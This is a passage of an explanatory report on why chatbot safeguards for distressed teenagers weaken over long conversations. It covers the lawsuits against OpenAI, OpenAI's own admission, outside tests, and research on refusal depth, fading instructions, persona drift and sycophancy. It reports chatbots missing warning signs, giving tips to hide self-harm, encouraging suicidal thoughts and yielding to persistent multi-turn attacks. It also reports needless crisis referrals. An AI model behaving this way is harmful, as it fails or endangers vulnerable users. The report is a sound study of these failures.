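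The Raine suit is still open. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered it and similar suits into one proceeding, the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits at that point. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers at a July hearing expected the total to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still finding out whether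 the law can hold the company responsible.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. A court could rule on that question without determining what happened to the safeguards over those months.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that conversations about schoolwork and photo captions became dark and philosophical, largely at ChatGPT's prompting, and that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when his son wrote about suicide. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, this happened months after OpenAI announced large improvements.

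### What OpenAI conceded

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of weaknesses in ChatGPT's handling of people in distress. One was that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, OpenAI wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline the first time a user talks of suicide, but much later in the same long exchange it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a spokesperson repeated the admission on 27 August.

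OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the problem is real. The company can study conversations that outside researchers will never see, and while facing a wrongful-death suit it has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But OpenAI did not specify how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken, how often this happens, or in which models.

A short test would miss the fault in OpenAI's example, because a tester who mentions suicide once, sees the chatbot suggest a hotline and stops would record a pass.

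A long conversation can take place in one thread or across many. Within a single thread, the model reads the earlier messages along with each new one. If the user starts a new thread every day, the model has information from earlier threads only when a memory feature carries it over. The Raines' complaint describes thousands of chats over seven months, with a memory that stored personal details, so it seems to involve both kinds. OpenAI's admission was about single threads. For separate threads, it wrote only that it was researching how to keep the model's behaviour safe across them.

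The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, also told CNBC that his team had tried several chatbots and found the problem worst in GPT-4o, especially on the paid tier. This claim comes from one side of a lawsuit and would need published data to carry much weight.

### Four chatbots, tested short and long

The fullest outside comparison of short and long conversations with teenage users is Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (14 November 2025). Its researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which studies technology and mental health. They tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI through teenage accounts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 without teenage protections because Anthropic requires users to be adults.

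The scenarios covered 13 mental-health conditions, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and drew on the psychiatrists' experience with patients. In single-turn tests, the testers sent each chatbot one clear statement and judged its reply. In multi-turn tests, they played a teenager whose symptoms came out gradually and indirectly over an extended conversation. They judged whether the chatbot recognised that the user might be in danger and took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

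In the single-turn tests, all four chatbots generally handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm well. They took the statement seriously, gave crisis resources and urged the user to talk to a trusted adult. In the longer conversations, the testers found that the chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", warning signs spread over several messages that together indicate something serious.

When a tester told ChatGPT plainly about self-harm, it named two crisis lines and encouraged the user to tell an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester only alluded to self-harm and asked for help hiding the marks before swimming practice, and ChatGPT recommended products. With Gemini, a tester played a girl who had not slept for two days and felt wonderful, which can be a sign of mania. Gemini warned her that this was dangerous, and warned her again when she brushed it off. But when she then wrote excitedly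 about her exam, Gemini praised her energy and wrote her a study plan.

The Gemini exchange is the better evidence that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Gemini had already identified the danger, the girl still hadn't slept, and only her insistence had changed. The ChatGPT comparison is harder to interpret because the longer conversation was also vaguer. A chatbot might have missed the same hint in the first message, as some did in the JMIR pilot study. The same difficulty affects the whole assessment, since its single-turn tests used explicit statements and its multi-turn tests used indirect ones. The gap between them therefore combines the effects of length and indirectness, and these results can't be used to separate the two.

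It may not matter much to a parent why a chatbot's safeguards fail in a long conversation. Teenagers often hint at things over many messages, so a chatbot that only handles blunt statements will fail them whatever the reason. The reason matters more to a developer, because a model that stops following its training as a conversation gets longer needs a different fix from one that never learned to recognize hints.

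Common Sense Media suggests that chatbots process each message "somewhat independently". That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the clues were probably in the model's context, and it gave them too little weight.

Claude was a partial exception. In one conversation, a tester described trouble concentrating, getting a large tattoo on impulse and suddenly wanting to leave school. Claude connected these signs, expressed more concern as the conversation went on, and kept urging the user to talk to a counsellor or parent even as the user played the problem down. Meta AI, given a similar story, encouraged the break from school and asked where the user would go first. Claude did less well with signs of an eating disorder, which it treated as a stomach problem for several messages. Still, its performance shows that chatbots don't have to become less safe as conversations get longer. Each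 message adds evidence, and a model that uses it well should become more careful as the signs accumulate.

The assessment is mostly qualitative. It reports excerpts and verbal judgements rather than failure rates, and its methodology does not give the number of conversations, their length in turns, or how often the reviewers agreed with each other. "Degraded dramatically" could describe a fall from 95% to 80% or from 95% to 20%. The psychiatrists were well placed to recognise these failures, and the excerpts convincingly show that they happen, but not how common they are or at what point in a conversation they tend to begin.

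### Persistence, length and a small pilot

Two 2026 studies, neither about teenagers, measured a similar decline in conversations where the user tries to get something harmful from the model.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares two ways of pursuing the same harmful goal. In the first, the user puts the whole goal into one request. In the second, another language model plays a user who works towards it over several turns, building on each reply. All three models tested gave far more harmful help in the second case, including models that had looked robust when asked outright. But like Common Sense Media's comparison, this one can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a goal that is harder to see, because spreading the goal over several messages changes both.

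*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) comes closer to measuring the decline, because the researchers scored safety throughout each conversation and not only at the end. The models usually responded safely to the first message, but the share of safe replies fell as the user kept pursuing the harmful aim. This happened in models from different developers, so the weakness is not peculiar to one company's training. The researchers attribute the decline to the user's persistence rather than to the number of turns alone, but their experiments don't isolate a cause.

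These studies involve attackers, so they don't directly show how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. But someone who comes back to the same dark subject every night, and argues each time the chatbot suggests getting help, may put similar pressure on it without meaning to. The girl who insisted she was fine to study without sleep did something like this in three messages.

To separate the effect of length from the effects of persistence and vagueness, researchers could keep the worrying message the same and vary only the amount of harmless conversation before it. If the reply got worse after two hundred turns about homework and football, length would be the cause.

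Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a pilot study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ran each of nine invented personas through three 12-turn conversations, 27 in all. The chatbot received periodic prompts meant to keep it grounded in one conversation, a single safety instruction in another, and nothing extra in the third. Two OpenAI models gave each conversation one score, from −1 to 4, for how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs.

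Conversations with periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower on average than those with no intervention, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.73. Nine personas is a very small sample, but the result was consistent. The researchers compared it with all 512 (2⁹) ways of flipping the signs of the nine differences. Their p-value of 0.0078 is 4/512, the second lowest possible, which implies that eight of the nine personas scored lower with grounding and that the ninth was a tie or a slight reversal. The effect is therefore unlikely to be pure chance among these nine personas. The test doesn't show whether it would hold for other personas or for real people, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it would.

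The pilot's title mentions safety degradation, but its design could not measure any. Each conversation got a single score, so early and late turns can't be compared, and there was no single-turn version to compare with the 12-turn one. The pilot also scored agreement with unsupported beliefs, not replies about self-harm. The scoring was not fully blind. Although the researchers removed the added prompts before scoring, a simple statistical test based on the chatbot's style still correctly identified which of the three conditions a conversation came from in 15 of 27 cases, compared with 9 expected by chance. The same differences in style could have influenced the judging models.

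In the pilot, Liu and colleagues found no detectable difference between periodic grounding and the one-time instruction (−0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18). If a safety instruction wore off within a dozen turns, repeating it would probably have helped. The two interventions differed in content as well as timing, so this is only weak evidence, but 12 turns may be too few to see the problem OpenAI described. Someone having 300 chats a day would soon exceed that number.

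### How much has ChatGPT improved?

OpenAI has published several figures on its progress, and they measure quite different things.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reports test results for an update to GPT-5 made on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental-health clinicians. Automated graders scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They judged that the updated model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the 15 August version.

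Like OpenAI's later under-18 tests, this one used selected hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not an everyday failure rate. The selection may also make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, that it built a related set of tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. Some failures in any such set will have happened by chance, and a new model will tend to do better on those cases even if it is no safer overall. The gain is probably real, however, because other measurements also show an improvement.

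In a sample of 630 hard self-harm conversations, clinicians also found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics they rated, so even experts often differ on what counts as an acceptable reply. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in live traffic. That estimate reflects both the new model and other safeguards introduced around the same time. OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so better training can't account for the whole drop.

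None of those results separates long conversations from short ones, and neither does the addendum. It reports that the share of replies free of disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in the test category for self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in the category for self-harm instructions.

For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate test from realistic scenarios, again chosen because they were likely to produce failures. It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this test. The accompanying text does not give the number of conversations, their length or the older model's score, or specify whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. A 95% rate per conversation would mean that one in twenty conversations fails, while the same rate per reply would give a 50-reply conversation only about an 8% chance of containing no failures, if failures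 are independent.

OpenAI says that users in the test ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Those are explicit requests, the kind that refusal training handles best. This probably explains how OpenAI could report such a high score within weeks of Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT's behaviour in realistic scenarios was "largely unchanged" after the October update. Common Sense Media's testers agreed that ChatGPT did well with explicit statements, and noticed that it now more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. But they found that it was poor at recognising a danger that the user never named.

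By early 2026 OpenAI was working on that problem. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, mentions new tests that simulate extended mental-health conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, reports that the company had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. OpenAI also added safety summaries, which carry these signs between conversations. In long single conversations, the company reports that safe-response performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

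These percentages describe how often the model gave the intended safe reply in conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, the number or length of the conversations, or the model behind the single-conversation figures. It also does not make clear whether 50% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a teenager would be much better off with the second.

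Whether the 50% gain was relative or in percentage points, ChatGPT must have failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of these self-harm tests before the update. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate was at most about 67% if the gain was relative, and at most 50% if it was in percentage points. The tests were deliberately hard cases, and the result doesn't contradict the earlier 95%, which came from a different test. But it suggests that a model can be very reliable at refusing explicit requests late in a conversation and still be poor at recognizing what the conversation has been about.

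The improvement is probably real, and it targets the weakness that outside testers had found. But OpenAI does not break any of these results down by age, so they don't show how much safer long conversations have become for teenagers.

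## Why does a model's behaviour change as a conversation grows?

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and only the context changes. If a safeguard works early in a conversation and fails later, it must depend on features of the context that long conversations tend to lose. Researchers have several overlapping ideas about what those features are, but only some of the experiments behind these ideas involved users in distress, real or simulated.

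### Training on short exchanges

Developers do most of their safety training on short examples, with feedback on one reply at a time, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A model trained this way has had little training in refusing on the fiftieth turn. The paper's measurements fit this account. Against a persistent attacker, three open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at first, 38% to 61% of the time by the sixth reply, and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

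But the attacker wanted medical advice or weapons information, not comfort, and the experiment didn't vary the training. Testing the explanation directly would require training two copies of a model on safety examples that differ only in length.

A related weakness shows up within a single reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in models of that time depended heavily on their first few words. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The version with safety training began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time and never complied. The version with only pretraining gave harmful replies 69% of the time. When they made this second version start with an apology and a refusal, the figure fell to 2%, so a few opening words prevented harmful replies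 almost as well as safety training did. Conversely, once a safety-trained model was some way into a harmful answer, it often carried on.

Training had given the models little reason to stop a harmful reply once they had started it. People who write example replies don't normally write one that starts by helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a partly harmful reply for the grader to penalize.

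Qi and colleagues tested single requests, not long conversations or distress, so any link to long conversations is an inference. The inference is plausible because replies in a long, supportive chat tend to open with sympathy, so the trained refusal may never start. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that signs of harmful content in the network's internal values grow clearer as a reply goes on, even when the reply doesn't change course. This suggests that the model often has the information it needs but doesn't use it.

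### Instructions that fade

Companies also steer models with written instructions at the top of the context, such as a note that the account belongs to a teenager. These instructions can lose influence as more text follows them. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a toy example in which a user tells a model to begin every reply with the letter "o", and the model does so only once. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

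The proposed cause lies in attention, the part of the network that weighs earlier text when computing the next piece. The weights always add up to one, so every new message competes with the old ones. If attention were spread evenly, an instruction of *P* tokens (the small pieces in which models read text) followed by *t* more would get a share of

*P / (P + t)*

If a model spread its attention evenly over a conversation, a 200-token instruction would receive 20% of it after 800 further tokens and 1% after 19,800. Real attention is uneven, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect in small models by following two different openings with identical text and comparing the network's internal values. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−α, where *t* is the amount of text and α was between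 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when there is ten times as much text. The measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens and use encyclopedia text, so they don't show how much this matters to someone in distress.

The best test on distress comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, and inserted them at depths of up to 200 speaker turns into five therapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. They then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify the statements. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The models' scores declined with depth in every model family, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start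 and at 200 turns.

Repeating the instructions late in the therapy transcripts restored a median of 89% of the performance the top models had lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the instructions having less effect over time, rather than from an inability to recognise suicidal thoughts. The content of the earlier conversation mattered as well as its length. The drop was largest after adversarial text, where a reminder restored only 38% of the loss. The models also only had to label a statement, which is easier than deciding how to reply, as a chatbot must. They started from a high level, and eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns.

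The tendency of instructions to lose influence as a conversation grows can't explain every change in behaviour, because refusal training is stored in the model's weights, not in the context. But anything important that the user wrote early on could lose influence in the same way.

### The pull of earlier replies

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text in the same style, so once its replies have turned intimate, gloomy or conspiratorial, later replies are more likely to take the same tone.

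The long adversarial conversations offer one sign of this. After 30 or 40 messages, the attacker's messages became milder, with about half or more of them rated safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have recovered. (A mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

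*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 vulnerable people talking to six models for 16 turns. Each person appeared in two equally distressed versions, one of which also held a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission. In the last four turns, the user expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed to outside help at least once during those turns in 66% of the distress-only conversations and in 22% of the delusional ones. Yet when asked, the models rated the user's distress nearly the same in both versions, which suggests that the weaker models could recognise the distress but didn't act on it.

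The failure was linked to how often a model had accepted the user's premises. In delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44). In distress-only conversations, they were associated with slightly more (0.26), presumably because a premise like "I haven't slept" is usually true and accepting it does no harm. Aquilina and colleagues hypothesise that acceptance builds up as "narrative debt". The correlation doesn't show that accepting the premises caused models to offer less help.

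### Drifting out of character

Training after pretraining teaches a model to write as one character, a helpful assistant, but some emotional conversations seem to make it keep to that character less reliably.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this. They had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the networks' internal values. These varied mainly along a line from assistant-like roles to theatrical and mystical ones, and the researchers could place any reply on it. They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at first with an emotionally attached user but by the end was encouraging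 suicidal thoughts.

Drift isn't always harmful, since a model can leave the assistant character and play an angel. In a separate test that used harmful requests rather than distress, a model's position on the line had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful replies, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

The word "drift" may also be misleading, because it suggests a slow slide. The models seem to have been responding mainly to the user's latest message, and these messages became more emotional as the conversation went on. The latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Like the therapy transcripts, this suggests that a model's behaviour depends on the content of a conversation as well as its length.

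Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and used other AI models to play the users. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift across 23 frontier models, but in very long coding sessions, and the drift mainly affected tone and self-description. A single reminder largely restored the models' usual manner.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Training can produce it by accident, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. In a long conversation, the user has more chances to pressure the model, and the model has more of the user's views in its context.

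In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), when users offered no evidence, models gave in to them on medical questions in 2.0% of single-turn tests and 8.7% of multi-turn tests. Fake sources made models give in more often in single-turn tests but less often in multi-turn tests, so repeated pressure differs from a single attempt in more than strength.

Emotion can add to the effect. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models for verdicts on people's posts, sometimes after the user had mentioned their mood in an earlier message. When the user had mentioned distress, Claude switched from a verdict against the user to one in the user's favour 16 percentage points more often. The posts were not about a crisis, but the result suggests that upset users may get less honest answers. In a study of crises, Aquilina and colleagues found that runs of emotional validation were associated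 with fewer offers of help, whether or not the user was deluded.

Memory features may carry the problem from one conversation to the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to increases in agreement of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

These figures depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests for counting every changed answer as sycophantic, even when the user had given the model a good reason to change it. It scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, which matters here because a distressed teenager needs empathy.

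### When no single message looks dangerous

A model could avoid all of these problems and still miss a danger that no single message contains.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to help him write to his rugby coach. He explains that he has a concussion and his doctor has told him not to play for three weeks. Over the next hour he asks about a French essay, a birthday present for his sister and a film. Then he asks for a warm-up routine for Saturday's match.

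The wording of the last question gives no sign of danger, as with the campus maps in the violence test, and a chatbot that read only that message should answer it. The first message is harmless too, even responsible. The danger appears only when the model connects the two. To reply well, it has to give weight to the doctor's advice after an hour of unrelated talk, connect it with Saturday, and raise it before giving the boy what he asked for. Dilution could lead the model to give the advice too little weight, and sycophancy could lead it to answer without raising the advice first.

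Distress is often harder to spot, because the user may never state the important fact. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of users are in serious trouble, and that remarks about poor sleep, skipped meals, missed classes, lost interest and avoiding friends are each three times as common among them as among everyone else. One such remark raises the probability of serious trouble from 1% to about 3%. All five raise it to 71%, if the remarks are otherwise independent, because the odds triple with each remark, from 1 to 99 at the start to 243 to 99 after the fifth. A system that judges each message separately would put the probability at about 3% each time, which is little reason to act.

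Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote an everyday conversation of 21 turns in a young person's informal voice. The user asks for help with tasks such as writing a message to a friend or planning a meal, and gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The hints all come in the last message in one version, and one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, in the other. The support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

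GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. Both versions of the conversations had the same length and the same everyday requests, so length can't explain the gap. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the hints were spread out.

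The 3% reflects a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the workers wanted more than that in eight of the nine scenarios. Peart and colleagues also scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at turn 11 and then moved on would have scored badly. They tested the models through the API, with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and filters that companies usually add. None of this explains why the Claude models did so much better, since they were tested in the same way.

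Chatbots can respond better to signs of suicide risk when a user's messages are gathered into one prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on eight five-turn scenarios of rising suicide risk. The chatbots intervened appropriately and in time in 12 of 24 cases during a normal conversation, and in 21 of 24 when a single prompt contained all the user's messages so far without the chatbot's replies. That prompt also told the chatbot to consider everything in it, so the improvement could come from the instruction, from gathering the messages or from leaving out the replies. ChatGPT did equally well in both formats.

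The same pattern appears in chatbots built for mental health. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested three that had passed direct crisis tests, and all three failed when simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns.

### How small failure rates add up

Even without any of these mechanisms, rare failures would add up over the replies in a long conversation, just as they do over many conversations. Suppose each reply is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 300 replies is

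1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

So a model that fails once in a thousand replies would fail about one in four users who receive 300.

Real failures tend to cluster, which lowers this figure. If one reply in a thousand still fails on average but failures come in runs of ten, there are a tenth as many separate incidents, and a user's chance of meeting one falls to about 3%. This is better for most users but much worse for the few who get ten bad replies in a row. The mechanisms above would produce such clusters, because once a model has replied as if a false premise were true, its later replies tend to build on that premise.

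The probability of at least one failure is higher if the failure rate rises as the conversation grows. If the rate climbs steadily from one in a thousand at the first reply to one in a hundred at the three-hundredth, that probability is about 81%. Testing only first replies would still give a safety rate of 99.9%.

Both effects appear in *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves without a doctor but were not described as distressed. The share of unsafe replies was 26% at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. If failures had been independent at those rates, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 72%, because failures clustered in the same conversations. If the rate had stayed at 26% and failures had been independent, the figure would have been 60%. The higher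 rates at later turns therefore raised the share of conversations with an unsafe reply by more than the clustering lowered it.

### What more training could fix

More training should help most where training caused the problem, and shallow refusals are the clearest case. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the reply and made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from training in stages. Between 20 and 100 tokens into a reply, its models suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training.

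Training can probably also make models accept false premises less often. In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Aquilina and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the training data, which they could not check.

The best evidence on risk spread over many messages is Claude Opus 5's 87% result, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of it comes from training. OpenAI has described its method more fully. In May 2026, it announced gains in long single conversations. It also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses for suicide and self-harm improved by 39% when the warning signs came from separate conversations. That gain reflects both new training and the safety summaries.

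Peart and colleagues ran their tests in June and July, after this announcement, and GPT-5.5 still did badly. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI had concentrated on acute danger, while the support workers gave only hints and never stated a crisis. The tests, run through the API, also may not have included the summaries. Together, the results suggest that this kind of training works on the dangers it targets but may not help much with others.

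Fading instructions seem harder to fix through training. Xiang found that trained networks lost the influence of their opening text faster than untrained ones. He also proved that, under certain conditions, this influence must eventually shrink towards zero, though the proof gives no useful limit at the lengths he measured. A simpler remedy is for the software around the model to repeat the instruction. Lu and colleagues also worked outside training to counter character drift, keeping the network's internal values within the assistant's normal range while it wrote. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. In replayed conversations with distressed users, it also led the models to encourage contact with other people.

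Training can make a model fail less often, but the chance of at least one failure still grows with each reply, however much training the model gets. To keep that chance to 1% over 300 independent replies, a model could fail no more than about once in 30,000 replies.

A model trained to connect scattered hints will get some of the connections wrong. The boy with the concussion, for example, might want the warm-up routine for a teammate. Peart and colleagues recommend testing models on conversations whose remarks are mild and don't indicate a problem, even when taken together, such as one in which a user mentions a single late night.

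## When is refusing the wrong reply?

A chatbot can withhold every dangerous detail and still fail a teenager who needs help. If a 14-year-old writes that she has hardly slept for a week and can't see the point of anything, she hasn't asked for anything the chatbot should refuse. To reply well, the chatbot would need to find out how much danger she is in and try to get another person involved. A model can be very good at declining harmful requests without having learned to do either.

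### Crisis referrals before and after ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, which found that ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed the 390 mental-health prompts in advance and marked 201 as warranting a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched its teenage mode, and recorded what the replies contained.

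| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

In both rounds, ChatGPT named no resource in about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. The drop of three percentage points after the launch could easily be chance, since it amounts to about six prompts out of 201. But the replies that did name a resource covered fewer kinds, an average of 1.9 of the three before the launch and 1.6 after it.

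The averages hide big differences between conditions. For depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and for psychosis from 64% to 32%. For substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of replies named a resource of some kind in both rounds. (The 201 prompts covered about a dozen conditions, so some of these percentages come from very few prompts.)

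ChatGPT also almost stopped asking questions. Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. In one prompt, the user says that a friend has sent a picture of an injury, said goodbye and stopped answering. Good advice depends on knowing where the friend is. The share of replies with urgent wording, such as an instruction to call emergency services, fell from 88% to 78%.

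The replies became about half as long but harder to read. On the same mental-health prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth, and the share of replies at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%. The reading-level formula uses only syllable counts and sentence length, so it can overstate the difficulty of a familiar long word like "emergency". But some replies used terms such as "electrolytes" and "phantosmia", which a frightened 13-year-old may well not understand.

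The Institute's clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. As with the refusal tests, the teenage mode may not have caused the differences. OpenAI rejects the assessment more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work.

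### Is a hotline the right thing to count?

For its most severe categories of harm, the Youth AI Safety Institute requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. It prioritizes catching disclosures over avoiding false alarms because a miss can be fatal, but it doesn't require perfection, which humans don't achieve either. ChatGPT fell short in three of the five categories: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs detached from reality. The 95% threshold is a judgement informed by clinical advice, not a measured point below which more teenagers come to harm.

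A threshold like this measures recall, the share of real dangers that the chatbot catches, but not precision, the share of its alarms that are real. A chatbot that put a hotline number under every message, including questions about algebra, would score 100%.

The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. The Institute worries that teenagers who keep getting needless referrals will stop reading them and miss one that matters. However, the Institute's definition of a resource includes named professionals, so some of the 27 replies may simply have advised seeing a pediatrician, which is sensible advice for someone who thinks they have ADHD.

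A needless referral can do harm in other settings. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models on prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients revisit a traumatic memory to learn that they can bear the distress. Reviewers flagged 274 cases in which a model inappropriately brought up hotlines or emergency services during an exercise. Gemini produced 139 of these and Claude Sonnet only two, so models can learn to distinguish distress from an emergency.

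The Institute's count can also be too strict, because it doesn't treat advice to tell a trusted adult as a resource. A reply that urged a 13-year-old to wake her mother immediately would count as a miss if it named nobody else. The combined figure is fairer than the hotline figure, since a pediatrician may help a girl with an eating disorder more than a hotline would. ChatGPT never named a hotline for the eating disorder prompts, but it gave some resource for 83% of them after the launch. Neither figure shows much about the rest of the reply. Naming a resource is a reasonable minimum when someone is in danger and is easy to check, but a chatbot can do it with a stock sentence.

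### When the user declines help

Chatbots are now very good at giving a first referral to outside help when a user explicitly discloses suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user, who had no stated age, began each conversation with such a disclosure. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, which is close to perfect by the hotline standard.

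The script then had the user decline each referral, up to ten times, before changing the subject to medieval history. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first "no". Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. For all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

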